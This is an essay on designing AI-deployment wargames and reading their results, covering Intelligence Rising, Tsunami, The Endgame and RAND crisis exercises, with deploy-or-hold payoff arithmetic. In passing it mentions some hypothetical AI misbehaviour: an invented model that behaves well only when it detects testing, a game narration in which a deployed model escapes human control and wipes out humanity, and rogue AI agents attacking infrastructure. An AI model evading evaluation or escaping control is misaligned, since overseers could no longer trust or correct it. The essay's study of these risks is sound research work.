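# Wargames about AI deployment decisions: how to design them and what their results show

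## What these games are and what they can be evidence for

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people take assigned roles and make decisions in a situation that changes as they play. Wargames need not be about war; organisers have also built them about disasters, business competition and new technology. Since about 2017 researchers have used them to study AI, including deployment decisions. A deployment decision is a choice by a lab (a company that develops the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems) to release, restrict, delay or withdraw a system, or to use it only internally. Outsiders rarely see how a lab reaches such a decision, and nobody can rerun one under different conditions, as they can with a game. But it is hard to know how far a choice made in a game is evidence about the real one.

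An invented lab has just finished training a model stronger than any on sale. Twice in the last week of testing, the model behaved well only when there were signs that it was being tested, and the safety team cannot explain why. A rival is perhaps two months behind, and the lab has to decide whether to launch.

In a game of this decision, four players lead the lab as chief executive, head of safety, head of sales and a director who speaks for the investors. Three more run the rival, and two play government officials who can order a delay. The organisers give the players a scenario, which here consists of the test results, the cash in the bank and an unconfirmed report of the rival's launch date. Each turn represents a month. Each team writes down its moves for the turn without seeing the other teams' moves, and the facilitator, who leads the game, collects them.

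Suppose the lab delays for a month, and the rival, unaware of this, launches at once. Adjudication is the procedure for deciding what happens as a result, such as whether the rival's model sells or hurts anyone. It can rely on a fixed rule, a roll of the dice or the facilitator's judgement. Here the facilitator rules that the rival takes a fifth of the lab's customers. The facilitator then adds an inject, which is news that the organisers introduce during play. In this case, a newspaper has printed the safety team's memo. In the second turn the lab launches despite its doubts. A notetaker records the moves and the arguments for them, and the session ends with a debrief in which the players explain what they were trying to do. A run is one complete play of the game by one group.

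In one run, then, a lab launched after losing customers, and the facilitator chose how many it lost. Any finding has to come from events like this. Some games add a victory condition, which is a rule that determines when a player or team has won or lost, or a technology tree, which is a chart of the AI advances available in the game and the order in which players can reach them. Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, has both.

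### What counts as a wargame

The most often quoted definition of a wargame comes from Peter Perla, an American analyst and game designer. He defines it as a model or simulation of warfare that involves no actual forces, in which the decisions of players on opposing sides affect events and are affected by them. Rubel (2006) adopts this definition in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, still require human players and realistic decisions, but not warfare or an opponent. It is disputed whether a game played by language models still counts as a wargame.

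For evidence, the most important part of Perla's definition is the loop in which players' decisions change events and those events shape their next decisions. In the launch game, the lab's delay gave the rival an opening, and the lab then had to deal with the result. A tabletop exercise is a wargame run mainly as a facilitated discussion of a scenario, usually within a few hours. Many tabletop exercises lack this loop, because the second round of news is often the same whatever the players chose in the first. Rubel holds that an event is not a wargame at all if its only data are what participants said, and he reports that insiders call such an event a BOGSAT, a "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table".

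By that test, many AI exercises called wargames are discussions. This wider use of the word is now too common to resist, but Rubel's distinction still matters. Players in a game with a working loop make choices and face the consequences within the game, while people in a discussion give opinions about what people would do.

Wargaming long predates its use for AI strategy. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war. In the 1950s, two departments of RAND, an American research organisation, built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". The mathematicians wanted fixed moves with consequences set by rule, while the social scientists let players describe their actions in their own words and had a moderator decide the consequences. Analysts were gaming nuclear catastrophes by the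 1960s, and the US Naval War College played a Global War Game every year from 1979 to 2001. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy. Two years later, a design workshop in Oxford turned that exercise into the first rule-bound version of Intelligence Rising.

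### What people run them for

Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, distinguish three uses of wargames: teaching, exploration and analysis. Organisers use exploratory games to find possibilities, problems and options. They use analytic games to test a stated hypothesis, which requires running the same game repeatedly under controlled conditions. Goldblum and Reddie complain that people constantly mistake exploratory games for analytic ones. A group of eminent people plays once, something striking happens, and someone reports it in a briefing as a finding.

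The two kinds of research game differ in how settled their questions are, as well as in rigour. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, advice for sponsors in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks, warns that broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, whereas focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026), a paper on simulations for policy, argues that the problem must be defined before candidate answers can be evaluated, and that exploration is useful because the user's idea of the problem can still change. For example, players deciding when to launch may find by the second turn that their real difficulty is who in the company has the authority to stop a launch. An analytic game that only let players choose "launch" or "wait" would have missed that problem.

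Bartels (2020), a specialist in games for national security policy, sorts policy games more finely, into four types. Hogan and Brennen explain that the types differ in whether the game is meant to help people understand a problem or act on it, and in whether research on the problem is at an early stage or mature.

System exploration suits a new problem that people want to understand. The organisers draw out experts' mental models of how the problem's parts fit together and how it might develop. RAND's exercises with officials are of this type. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which the organisers wanted to know what players would try to make sense of first when AI agents that nobody controls attack American infrastructure.

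Games of alternative conditions compare decisions across different settings. They come later, once people know roughly which factors matter. In Goldblum and Reddie's example, some groups play a nuclear crisis with decision-support algorithms and others play it without them, to see whether the algorithms make escalation more likely.

Innovation games look for options that break with the status quo. In the launch game, the organisers might forbid both a full release and a full delay and see what the players invent. Real games usually mix types. The same RAND exercise was partly an innovation game, because Smith and colleagues also asked players which capabilities and plans they wished they had.

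In an evaluation game, the organisers judge what players do against a standard. Hogan and Brennen describe HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise in which a group draws a random AI incident, then a series of random injects, and responds to each. It would become an evaluation game if the organisers marked the responses against a lab's own incident plan, checking, for example, whether anyone consulted a lawyer and whether anyone knew how to switch the system off.

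### What sort of knowledge comes out

Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the Naval War College, starts with the kind of problem that games suit. He uses a scale from John Hanley, who also studies wargaming. The scale runs from problems an engineer can simply solve, to problems with known odds, to problems in which an opponent chooses freely, and finally to what Hanley calls structural indeterminacy, where people understand important elements of the problem too poorly to put it in any of the earlier forms. The launch decision belongs in this last category because nobody at the lab knows whether the model is dangerous, what the rival really has or how a government would react.

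Rubel argues that only a loosely structured tool is available for such problems, and that the knowledge it produces is loosely structured too. He calls this knowledge "indicative". At best, a game points to possibilities and potential causal links, and someone still has to judge whether they hold outside the game. Schwabe (1994) had said more bluntly in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that a good game yields better understanding but gaming is not a method of solution.

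Some of what people learn is firmer than that because it doesn't depend on the scenario. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency discovered that it had to request federal help formally and couldn't expect it to arrive automatically. If a lab learned from the launch game that no one on its staff is authorized to withdraw a model at the weekend, that finding would be equally solid, because it would be about the lab's real procedures.

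Edward Parson, who works on environmental policy and negotiation, asked the same question from outside the military in a 1996 chapter, *What Can You Learn from a Game?* The blog post *Parson* (2007) summarises the four uses of games that the chapter weighs. Parson thought games a poor tool for most experiments, since organisers can hardly repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. He thought most of their value to date lay in provoking new ideas. He also saw much promise in using them to bring together the technical and political sides of a problem, though this had been little tried. He was doubtful about using games to instruct decision-makers, because this assumes that a game's structure contains truths about the problem that the players lack, and that nothing else they know overrides those truths. In a game about AI, for example, the technology tree reflects its designers' beliefs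 about AI progress, and some players from AI labs may know better. Parson's remedy is to let the players criticise the game itself in a sober debrief, where they test its lessons against their own experience.

The blog's author objects that a game can be worth playing merely because it makes a busy official pay attention to a threat. That is fair, but only if the threat is real, as the author admits. Perla and McGrady go further, arguing that games change people because players live through a story and are responsible for what happens in it, which a report cannot offer. They add that this works "for good or ill". A vivid game based on a mistaken picture of AI would make its players more confident in that picture.

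Organisations can also refuse to learn from a game. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese fleet's staff gamed their plan, and the umpires reinstated a carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game. Rubel defends the umpires because the sinking had come from a freak roll of the dice. In his account, the real failure was the planners' response when somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet while it was attacking Midway. They had built the whole plan on surprise and had no time to start again, so they let the question drop. Rubel calls such results "whispers" and recommends sponsors with no stake in the answer. A lab that games its own launch a month before the date has a stake in the answer and little time to change its plan, so it is badly placed to heed such a result.

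### Artefacts and the two kinds of validity

A game artefact is a result that comes from the rules, the organisers or the setting rather than from the considerations that would drive the real decision. The loss of a fifth of the customers may be an artefact, because the facilitator supplied that figure. If the facilitator had said two per cent, the lab might have waited.

The Global War Game of 2000, which Rubel observed, put its players on the brink of war to study fast, networked command. A small cell of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, quickly approved aggressive action. The fleet struck first and won decisively, and the verdict afterwards was that speed of command was a very good thing. Rubel judged that the leadership had been too unrealistic for the game to support that verdict. An AI game has the same weakness whenever its organisers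 play the government, because labs that move fast will look wise if the organisers approve every launch to save time.

Players also distort a game's results. Rubel reports that they tend to be more aggressive than they would be in life, for three reasons: no lives are at stake, no subordinates protest at being put in danger, and the game has a last turn, so players don't have to plan for what follows. All three apply to a launch decision, especially the last, since a lab that ships a flawed model in the final turn never faces the consequences. But AI games also leave out pressures to launch, since the player acting as head of sales has no real quota to meet and no investors to answer to. Reasoning alone can't settle which omissions matter more, so it is unclear whether AI games exaggerate recklessness overall.

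Internal validity is the degree to which a difference in results was caused by the factor that the designers changed. Suppose a group whose rival is two months behind launches, while a group whose rival is a year behind waits. If the second group also had a more pessimistic facilitator, the comparison has little internal validity, because the facilitator may have caused the difference. External validity is the degree to which a result found in a game holds for real decisions. Even a perfectly controlled comparison between two groups of students can be weak evidence of how a chief executive would decide.

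*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way tension between analytical utility, contextual realism and engaging play. Adding detail makes a game more realistic but makes causes harder to isolate. Removing it makes measurements cleaner, but players may lose interest. Players can also read real places into a fictional setting. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation by the same researchers, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though the map had no such labels. Players given a fictional lab with a popular chatbot will very likely treat it as a real company, and the designers will then be measuring opinions about that company.

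### Five claims of rising strength

People may want to draw any of five claims from a game, each bolder than the one before it.

| Claim | In the launch game | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| This could happen | A lab delays, loses customers, then launches with its doubts unresolved | One run with informed players, and no artefact behind the result |
| This is why it might | The loss of customers changed the chief executive's mind | A record of the arguments, with players' choices kept apart from the facilitator's rulings, and a debrief |
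| This factor changes the choice | Labs launch sooner when a rival is close | Versions that differ in one respect, random assignment of players, many runs |
| This happens at such a rate | Labs in this position launch seven times in ten | Many independent runs, players who resemble the real deciders, scenarios as common in the game as in life |
| This will happen | This lab will launch in March | A record of earlier forecasts from games, checked against what labs then did |

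A single run can support the first claim, which is useful if nobody had thought of the possibility. Goldblum and Reddie allow that a game played once represents "a" potential future, though not the most likely one. Even this claim fails if the organisers steered the game. Rubel distinguishes rigidly assessed games, in which rules determine what happens, from freely assessed ones, in which umpires decide. Umpires in freely assessed games sometimes start with a situation that the session needs and work backwards to the events that would have produced it. When a crisis arises this way, the organisers had already chosen it. Rubel says such games can still expose defects in a plan, but they cannot show "who would win".

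Many specialists think wargames are most valuable for the second claim. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, states that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can reveal why and how an outcome came about. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, also focus on the reasoning and group dynamics behind a choice, and call the debrief essential for that reason. Rubel's procedure, which comes from the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz, is to establish the facts, trace effects back to causes, and evaluate the means. When analysts trace causes in a game, they have to separate the players' decisions from the umpires' rulings. Even complete notes can't rule out that players are wrong about their own reasons. In the launch game, for example, the lab lost customers and a newspaper printed the memo between the two turns, so the chief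 executive could sincerely but wrongly name the lost customers as the reason for a decision.

To find out, the organisers would have to run the game both with and without the leak. This is the third claim, and it requires an experiment in which they change only one factor, randomly assign players to versions, and complete enough runs to distinguish a pattern from chance. The unit of analysis is usually the run, so ten runs with nine players each give ten decisions to launch or wait, not ninety. Parson's doubt about experiments applies here because the games that organisers can repeat often enough are the simple ones. He made an exception for simple simulations of broadly applicable questions, such as basic negotiation. Goldblum and Reddie in effect try to bring policy questions within that exception by simplifying the game until they can repeat it.

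A game can show that a factor affects the outcome even when the rates it produces aren't meaningful in themselves. Hogan and Brennen had language models play the leaders of two invented countries, 20 times for each combination of temperaments. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves and 14 times with two hawks. They conclude that temperament affects the outcome, but warn against taking the raw probabilities seriously. Chance alone puts a margin of roughly 48 to 85 per cent around the result of 14 out of 20. Games with human players usually have far fewer runs. Labs that launched only half the time would still launch in all four runs of a four-run series about once in every sixteen series. Smith and colleagues, who had four runs of their scenario, put off looking for trends until they have more.

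More runs would increase the sample size, but a frequent result could still come from how the games were run. Rubel describes a military organisation that pooled many games and gave more weight to results that appeared more often. The same opinions kept appearing because the same senior experts kept attending. He also imagines two games in which several ships of one class sink. In the second, the umpires sank them on purpose to see how the staff would handle the reports, so the repeated losses aren't evidence of a weakness in the ship. A count of launches across AI games would also combine events with different causes. Rubel prefers to piece together what each game showed about the problem and to attach no significance to how often something occurred.

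The fifth claim is that something will happen. Rubel accepts that useful knowledge must be predictive in a weak sense, since a decision-maker who understands causes does better than one who guesses. But he concludes that a game "can never be truly predictive", because thousands of small accidents that no one controls also shape events. Past successes do not settle whether games can predict, either. Perla and McGrady compare the Navy's interwar games with one that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency played in July 2004, which did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina. Both cases concern how well games prepared people, not how well they forecast what people would do. To support the fifth claim, organisers would have to write down what their games imply about a particular lab's decision before the lab makes it, and then publish the wrong predictions along with the right ones.

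## Role-play games between competing labs and states

In Intelligence Rising, a role-play game, states and technology companies race to build the most advanced AI. Dozens of times, teams have had to choose between launching a system and waiting. In the four years of games that the game's facilitators have analysed, no team waited because it feared that its system was unsafe. This may be surprising, since many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. But teams gain very little by waiting under the rules, and the result is weaker evidence about real labs to the extent that the rules produced it.

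### One turn of the game

Four teams play as two states and two companies. In the version taught with the slides *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the teams are the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (a Chinese internet company). Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, as well as a stock of AI researchers, which the game calls talent. A turn takes about half an hour and represents two years, according to *Intelligence Rising*, the game's web page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

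Suppose the third turn of a game opens with negotiation. Alphabet's players offer to share their safety research with the American team in return for visas for foreign researchers, and the Americans agree. Each team then chooses two policy actions, which it can word however it likes, and at least one must be public. The American team announces the visas and secretly orders a cyber operation to find out what Tencent is building. Alphabet announces that it will share its safety research and secretly starts hiring Tencent's best engineers. The designers limited each team to two actions to make attention scarce. A government that uses one action on Taiwan and the other on winning an election has none left for AI until the next turn, two years later.

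Each team also has to assign all of its researchers. They can do basic research, which opens new levels of the technology tree, or turn the levels already open into products and capabilities. For example, a text-completion product adds a point to the budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Safety research uses the same people, so anyone assigned to it can't help the team in the race that turn. Suppose Alphabet puts nearly all its researchers on the next level of the tree and keeps that secret too.

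The teams commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's. The facilitator then uses dice to help resolve all the moves at once and narrates what happened in those two years. Teams that made secret moves learn the results privately. A shared score for global stability falls if nobody has dealt with trouble caused by new AI products, such as a wave of disinformation.

The tree's top level leads to either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that together are about as capable. The designers call both radically transformative AI. A team wins if it safely develops either one, or if one of its four powers stays three points ahead of the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if any team develops a top-level system without enough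 safety work. The slides list no win for a team that holds its system back, or for one whose rival succeeds safely.

### Who played, and how the facilitators reported it

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three. The players came from university courses, think tanks, student groups and training programmes, and four games were for AI companies. Five others, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. In at least ten games more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 others more than half were training for such work. All but seven games took place in Britain, in the United States or online.

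Three of the game's creators facilitated all 43 games and then wrote the study with a fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had facilitated none. The facilitators had a form to fill in after each game and completed it for 17 of them. Saeri gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Working alone, each then listed what decision-makers ought to know, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how their own views had changed. The three then met and grouped their answers.

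The findings are largely what three facilitators remember. They had also compared notes for years, so their agreement doesn't amount to three separate confirmations. They give few counts and mostly write "often" or "in quite a few games". They acknowledge these weaknesses, and add that people who both design and run a game will push its stories in particular directions. They also left out games that used a "policy tree", a menu of ways to govern advanced AI that the team introduced in 2023, so the study can't show whether players behave differently when good policies are easier to find.

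Memory of this kind is still a fair guide to events that recurred across games, and several did. When research is public, the companies almost always start racing. They spend a lot of time persuading both governments that safety matters, yet put most of their researchers on capabilities. As they near the top of the technology tree, they hurry to do the missing safety work or try to get the governments to pay for it. In most games, the states race by backing companies with funding, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, they compete directly, often by trying to nationalise a company.

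The games tend to end in violence or chaos. By the late turns, one bloc often leads in AI research and the other in cyber power, and a successful theft can wipe out the AI leader's advantage in a single move. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacks the leader to stop it from finishing. Often more than one team reaches the top level on the last turn. Each system then gets its own safety roll, and if any of them fails, the game ends badly for everyone.

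### The choice to delay

In almost all the games, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy a top-level system whether it wanted to delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. They highlight this because players had argued for safety in role, and many knew the subject well outside the game.

A later game, played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, ended the same way. A reporter watched it for TIME's 2025 feature *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. In a turn when human-level systems were within reach, no team put any resources into safety research. One team then deployed a model without being sure it was safe. In the moderator's narration, the model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

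Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report, in the same study, that some groups of players paused AI development before anyone had reached the top level, and that this frequently led to better endings. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but the two are compatible because the choices come at different moments. During an early pause, nobody has a winning system to give up, the other teams can stop as well, and there are turns left for safety research to help. When the facilitator offers a delay at the end, the team has the system that would win the game, a rival may be about to deploy its own, and there may be no next turn.

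We can't conclude that pausing caused the better endings. Groups that agree on a pause probably cooperate in other ways too, which could itself improve the ending. Facilitators also had to judge how safe an advanced system was, and did not all do so in the same way. A facilitator who believes that extra time makes AI safer will tend to rule that a system is safer after a pause. The study describes these pauses as "perhaps less realistic".

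### What the rules reward

A simple calculation shows how strongly the rules favour deploying. Suppose a team's system is safe with probability *p*. A rival will deploy its own system whatever the team does, and that system is safe with probability *q*. The outcome is worth 1 to the team if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and *v* if the team holds back and the rival succeeds safely.

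If the team deploys, both systems have to be safe, because everyone loses if either is unsafe. The game rolls for each system separately, so deploying is worth *pq*. If the team holds, only the rival's system has to be safe, so holding is worth *qv*. Holding is therefore better only if *v* is greater than *p*. The *q* cancels because the team needs the rival's system to be safe in either case.

The following numbers are purely illustrative, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report the odds that teams faced. Both *p* and *q* are 0.6.

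| The team's choice | Chance that no unsafe system is deployed | Worth to the team if *v* = 0 | If *v* = 0.5 | If *v* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Hold | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

Holding raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 36 to 60 per cent. A team that cares only about winning still deploys, because its expected payoff is 0.36 if it deploys and zero if it holds. If it values a rival's success half as much as its own, holding yields 0.30, so it still deploys.

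The result depends on *v*, the value a team places on a rival's safe success, and the rules leave *v* vague. Such a success is neither a win for the team that held back nor the collective loss. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game "implicitly zero sum, not explicitly", and players who treat it as zero sum will set *v* near zero. Outside a game, anyone who believed that an unsafe system could kill everybody would surely set *v* close to 1, since coming second is far closer to winning than to extinction. An executive who believed this would wait if *p* were 0.6.

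Real executives might still deploy, because they may also be confident in their own system. A lab that puts its chance of being safe at 99 per cent has to value a rival's success at more than 0.99 before holding back is the better choice. The result also depends on the assumption that the two systems fail independently. Real labs use similar methods, so their systems may well be safe or unsafe together. In the extreme case where they always are, a second deployment adds no danger and holding back gains nothing.

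With some extra assumptions, the same arithmetic applies to the early pauses. Suppose both teams could stop and do safety research until each system was 90 per cent likely to be safe. If both wait and then deploy, each succeeds with a probability of 0.9 times 0.9, or 0.81. A team that breaks the pause and deploys alone at 0.6 succeeds with a probability of only 0.6, assuming that its launch ends the game. Even a selfish team therefore does better by waiting if it trusts the other to wait. If it expects the other to cheat, the table above applies and it should deploy.

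If the teams expect research during the pause to raise the systems' safety only to 0.7, trust isn't enough to sustain it, because waiting together is worth 0.49 and cheating is worth 0.6. With these numbers, a pause holds without enforcement only if the teams expect it to raise safety above about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. Otherwise they need a way to check on each other and punish cheating. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, somebody usually defected.

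A purely selfish player who understood the rules would thus have deployed every time, which is enough to explain why no team delayed. But if a team was worried enough to put *p* at only 0.1, valuing a rival's success even slightly, at a *v* of 0.2, would have given it reason to hold. Most of these players knew about AI risk, and the facilitator had presented the option to hold. That nobody took it suggests that they placed almost no value on a rival's success, or didn't believe their system was very dangerous, or simply wanted to see how the story ended after four hours of play. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right. Rerunning the last turn with a rule that every team wins if the world ends up safe would help to distinguish them.

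The players may also have deployed because they were acting. The slides ask them to embody their character and act as it might. A safety researcher who plays Alphabet and deploys is then predicting what Alphabet would do, which may differ from what the researcher would do in its place. Some evidence suggests that such predictions deserve attention. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites experiments in which people forecast decisions in real conflicts. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position, while groups that acted out the roles and dealt with each other came much closer to what had happened. But the same paper reports that most players had some idea what the president of the United States cares about and can do, while many had little idea about the chief executive of a technology company,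 so their predictions are weakest for the actor that decides whether to deploy.

### Other patterns that the rules may have produced

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list their recurring patterns in a table beside the game mechanics most relevant to each, so readers can check the other findings in the same way. One pattern is a close finish, with several teams often reaching the top level on the last turn. In the example given, they do so because a breakthrough has become public. Sometimes a team made the breakthrough earlier, and sometimes the facilitator introduced it as an independent discovery. In some games, therefore, the rival that makes waiting futile is there because of the facilitator's inject.

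The study also reports that state teams react to problems late and without much invention, while stability drops from 7 to perhaps 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The slowness is largely an assumption of the game, because the designers made companies race ahead and cause trouble unless governments act early, and they allow a government two actions in two years. How the state teams used those actions is more informative. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while the companies were trying to reach the top of the technology tree.

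The finding on nationalisation has the least independent support. In these games China coordinates its companies more easily than the United States, and the facilitators conclude that nationalisation, especially alongside international agreements, gives the best chance of a safe outcome. But when the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator adds hurdles that represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge, so the difference between the two countries reflects the facilitators' own view of American and Chinese politics. The study's recommendation that governments examine nationalisation early may be sensible, but the games add little to the case for it.

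The game's procedure also partly explains broken agreements. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or try to defect. This suggests cheating to the teams, whereas a real government or lab would have to think of it by itself, find people willing to do it and keep them quiet. The rule does sensibly make cheating harder the more effort the teams have put into verification.

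The rules had less influence on some of the players' behaviour. The players of China and Tencent tended to sit together and plan their turns jointly, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. But the pairing was an obvious choice with only two states and two companies in the game.

### A lab as one player or several

In the 43 games, each lab was a small team that won or lost together. The two or three people playing Alphabet could disagree about how to win, but none had a personal reason to oppose a launch, as some people in a real company would. In the previous section's invented launch game, the head of safety might have resigned, and the director representing the investors might have refused to fund a delay. When nobody plays these roles, a company can't be divided by conflicting interests, and a launch needs only the agreement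 of two or three people who all want to win.

Intelligence Rising once came closer to this, in an eight-player version described by Avin and colleagues. A chief executive and a head of AI research shared control of each company, and a president and a defence chief shared control of each state. The designers wanted to study how a company weighs risky basic research against products that earn money soon. That split would bring out arguments over how to assign researchers, but it still gives no one the job of stopping a launch.

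A game designer proposes a finer division of roles in the essay *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, written in 2026 after a playtest of another game, The Endgame. The chief executive would allocate resources, the chief technology officer would train models and the chief operating officer would deal with other companies. Investors would play as individuals, each with stakes in particular companies and some control over what those companies do. No one inside the lab would represent safety, and the designer hesitates even to include safety nonprofits as players, partly because so many likely players already work in the field. A player-made variant of Intelligence Rising, *AGI development role playing game*, does add the AI alignment community as a team with its own goals, resources and weaknesses, but that team is outside the companies and has to persuade them.

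For a game about deployment decisions, the most useful extra role would probably be a head of safety who sees test results that the others don't, and who can delay a launch at some personal sacrifice. But each added role requires more players and more time, and people have to imagine one more job that they have never done. Lab staff could supply the missing knowledge, and the four games for AI companies show that they will sometimes play.

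The choice of companies also matters. The designers of Intelligence Rising picked large firms, and included Microsoft mainly because it had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. Start-ups appeared only as sudden outside events, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that small companies went on to build many of the leading systems. They kept the cast small because, in early free-form games, teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor directly govern it had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. That is a good reason to leave out artists or environmentalists, but a poor reason to leave out a start-up that trains frontier models. Such a company may have a single product line and need to raise more money within the year, so a delay that Alphabet would hardly notice could put it out of business. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, players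 could play as OpenAI or the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

### What happens inside a state

Intelligence Rising represents American politics mainly through elections. Every second turn, a dice roll decides who holds the presidency, adjusted for events such as unrest or foreign interference. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that American teams spent much of their time on elections, sometimes using their actions purely to win the next one. They also report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually broke up earlier agreements and tended to end badly for the world.

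The first of these observations follows fairly directly from having an election every two turns. The second depends on how people played their roles. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's, and they portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways. The facilitators take this variety as a sign of real uncertainty about what such a president would do, but it could just as well come from players guessing.

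Regulatory agencies have almost no role in the game. The facilitator can represent Congress or the courts with an extra dice roll, but no player runs an agency that has to decide, from incomplete test results, whether to allow a model's release. In the 2020 version, the second American player was the secretary of defense, which makes it natural to treat a new model as a weapon. A commerce secretary or the head of a testing institute might see the same model as a product that needs approval. Designers who want to study how a government would restrict a release need to include a player with the power to do so.

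China is harder to portray accurately, because most players came from Europe or the United States. One of the 43 games took place in Singapore and none in China. Players were more comfortable playing Western actors, and the facilitators say it isn't clear that confident players were accurate. The study nevertheless describes China as relatively rational, consistent and careful about safety. It also reports that when China wins, it is often in games where the teams have reduced the safety risks as far as possible.

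This is very weak evidence about Beijing. A player who cares about AI safety and is assigned the Chinese government faces no elections and can take over a company without much resistance, so that player is unusually free to act on a personal preference for caution. The games may be better evidence of what safety-minded Westerners would do with that much power. Even so, the facilitators write that over the years they have become more accepting of China winning an AI race, particularly under an agreement that protects the autonomy of Western states. They reason that losing a race is better than a global catastrophe, and they may be right, but they were persuaded partly by watching Westerners play China as they imagine it. Perla and McGrady's warning that games persuade people "for good or ill" seems to apply to the people who run them too.

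### Tsunami and The Endgame

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence built Tsunami, a game that focuses on states. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) explains that the game covers how national leaders make decisions about developing AGI and bringing it into their societies while they also face economic, military and cultural problems. RAND draws lessons about how nations might behave and how to design such games.

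Deployment in Tsunami is thus largely a national decision. A leader might hesitate because of unemployment or public hostility, or hurry because a neighbour's army is already using the technology. Intelligence Rising covers some of this through its stability score, but the last decision in that game usually depends on whether a single system is safe. Even in American public-private partnerships, the companies often kept the final decision on deployment. A game about national leaders is better suited to studying how quickly a country adopts AGI than whether a company's executives would hold back a finished model.

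The Endgame, by D. Scott Phoenix, covers a broad range of actors. About 40 people tested it in Berkeley over three rounds, in teams of three that played OpenAI, Anthropic, the American and Chinese governments, Capital, the Public, the AI and others. Teams had no budgets, researchers or other resources to spend. The OpenAI team, for example, could release a model by announcing it, and the game master decided what happened next.

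This avoids some of the artefacts in Intelligence Rising, because safety work does not have to draw on a stock of researchers, but it introduces others. A release uses up no resources, so a team has no reason to weigh it against waiting, and the consequences depend entirely on what one person considers plausible. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes how this worked in practice. Players were unsure how much they could do in a turn, and the United States and China went to war early. The team playing the Public did little except complain for two rounds, then attempted something like a coup against the American government, but the game never resolved the attempt.

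An earlier version had a European Union team, which Phoenix dropped because its players found little to do. Something similar happened to the minor teams in the early free-form games of Intelligence Rising. The EU is relevant to deployment decisions, since European regulators can restrict what labs sell there. But a team whose main power is regulation will have little to do in any game where a lab can release a model just by announcing it.

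The essay's author wants to build a successor and has two ideas about winning, each of which would change the deploy-or-hold calculation. One is to give every team its own public goals, so that several teams can succeed together, but everybody else loses if the AI reaches its goal. A rival's safe success would then hurt a team only if their goals clashed. The other is to have no victory conditions and see what people do, which the author thinks is more scientific but less satisfying to play. The value of a rival's success would then depend wholly on the players' judgement and how they understood their roles, so it would matter a great deal who was playing. Phoenix was due to present The Endgame to AI executives at a conference that same week.

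## Crisis exercises with officials

RAND's crisis exercises usually begin after AI has caused trouble somewhere, whereas the rival teams in Intelligence Rising decide whether to launch an AI system. RAND's players all advise the same government and have about two hours to work out what it should do. These exercises are a good way to learn what officials would want to know in a crisis, what they would wish they had prepared and where they would disagree. They are much less useful for learning how a lab or a foreign government would respond, because nobody plays those roles.

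RAND calls this format "The Day After". Its researchers used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in 1995. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, they ran the information warfare exercise six times in five months, revising it as they went to refine their ideas about a new kind of war. The scenario was a conflict between Iran and the United States over a threat to Saudi Arabia. Since spring 2025, the RAND centre that built Tsunami has used a modified version of the format for AI crises, in a programme called Infinite Potential.

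### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency, one of the programme's scenarios, requires no preparation from its players. Between 10 and 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the national security advisor, who has called the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

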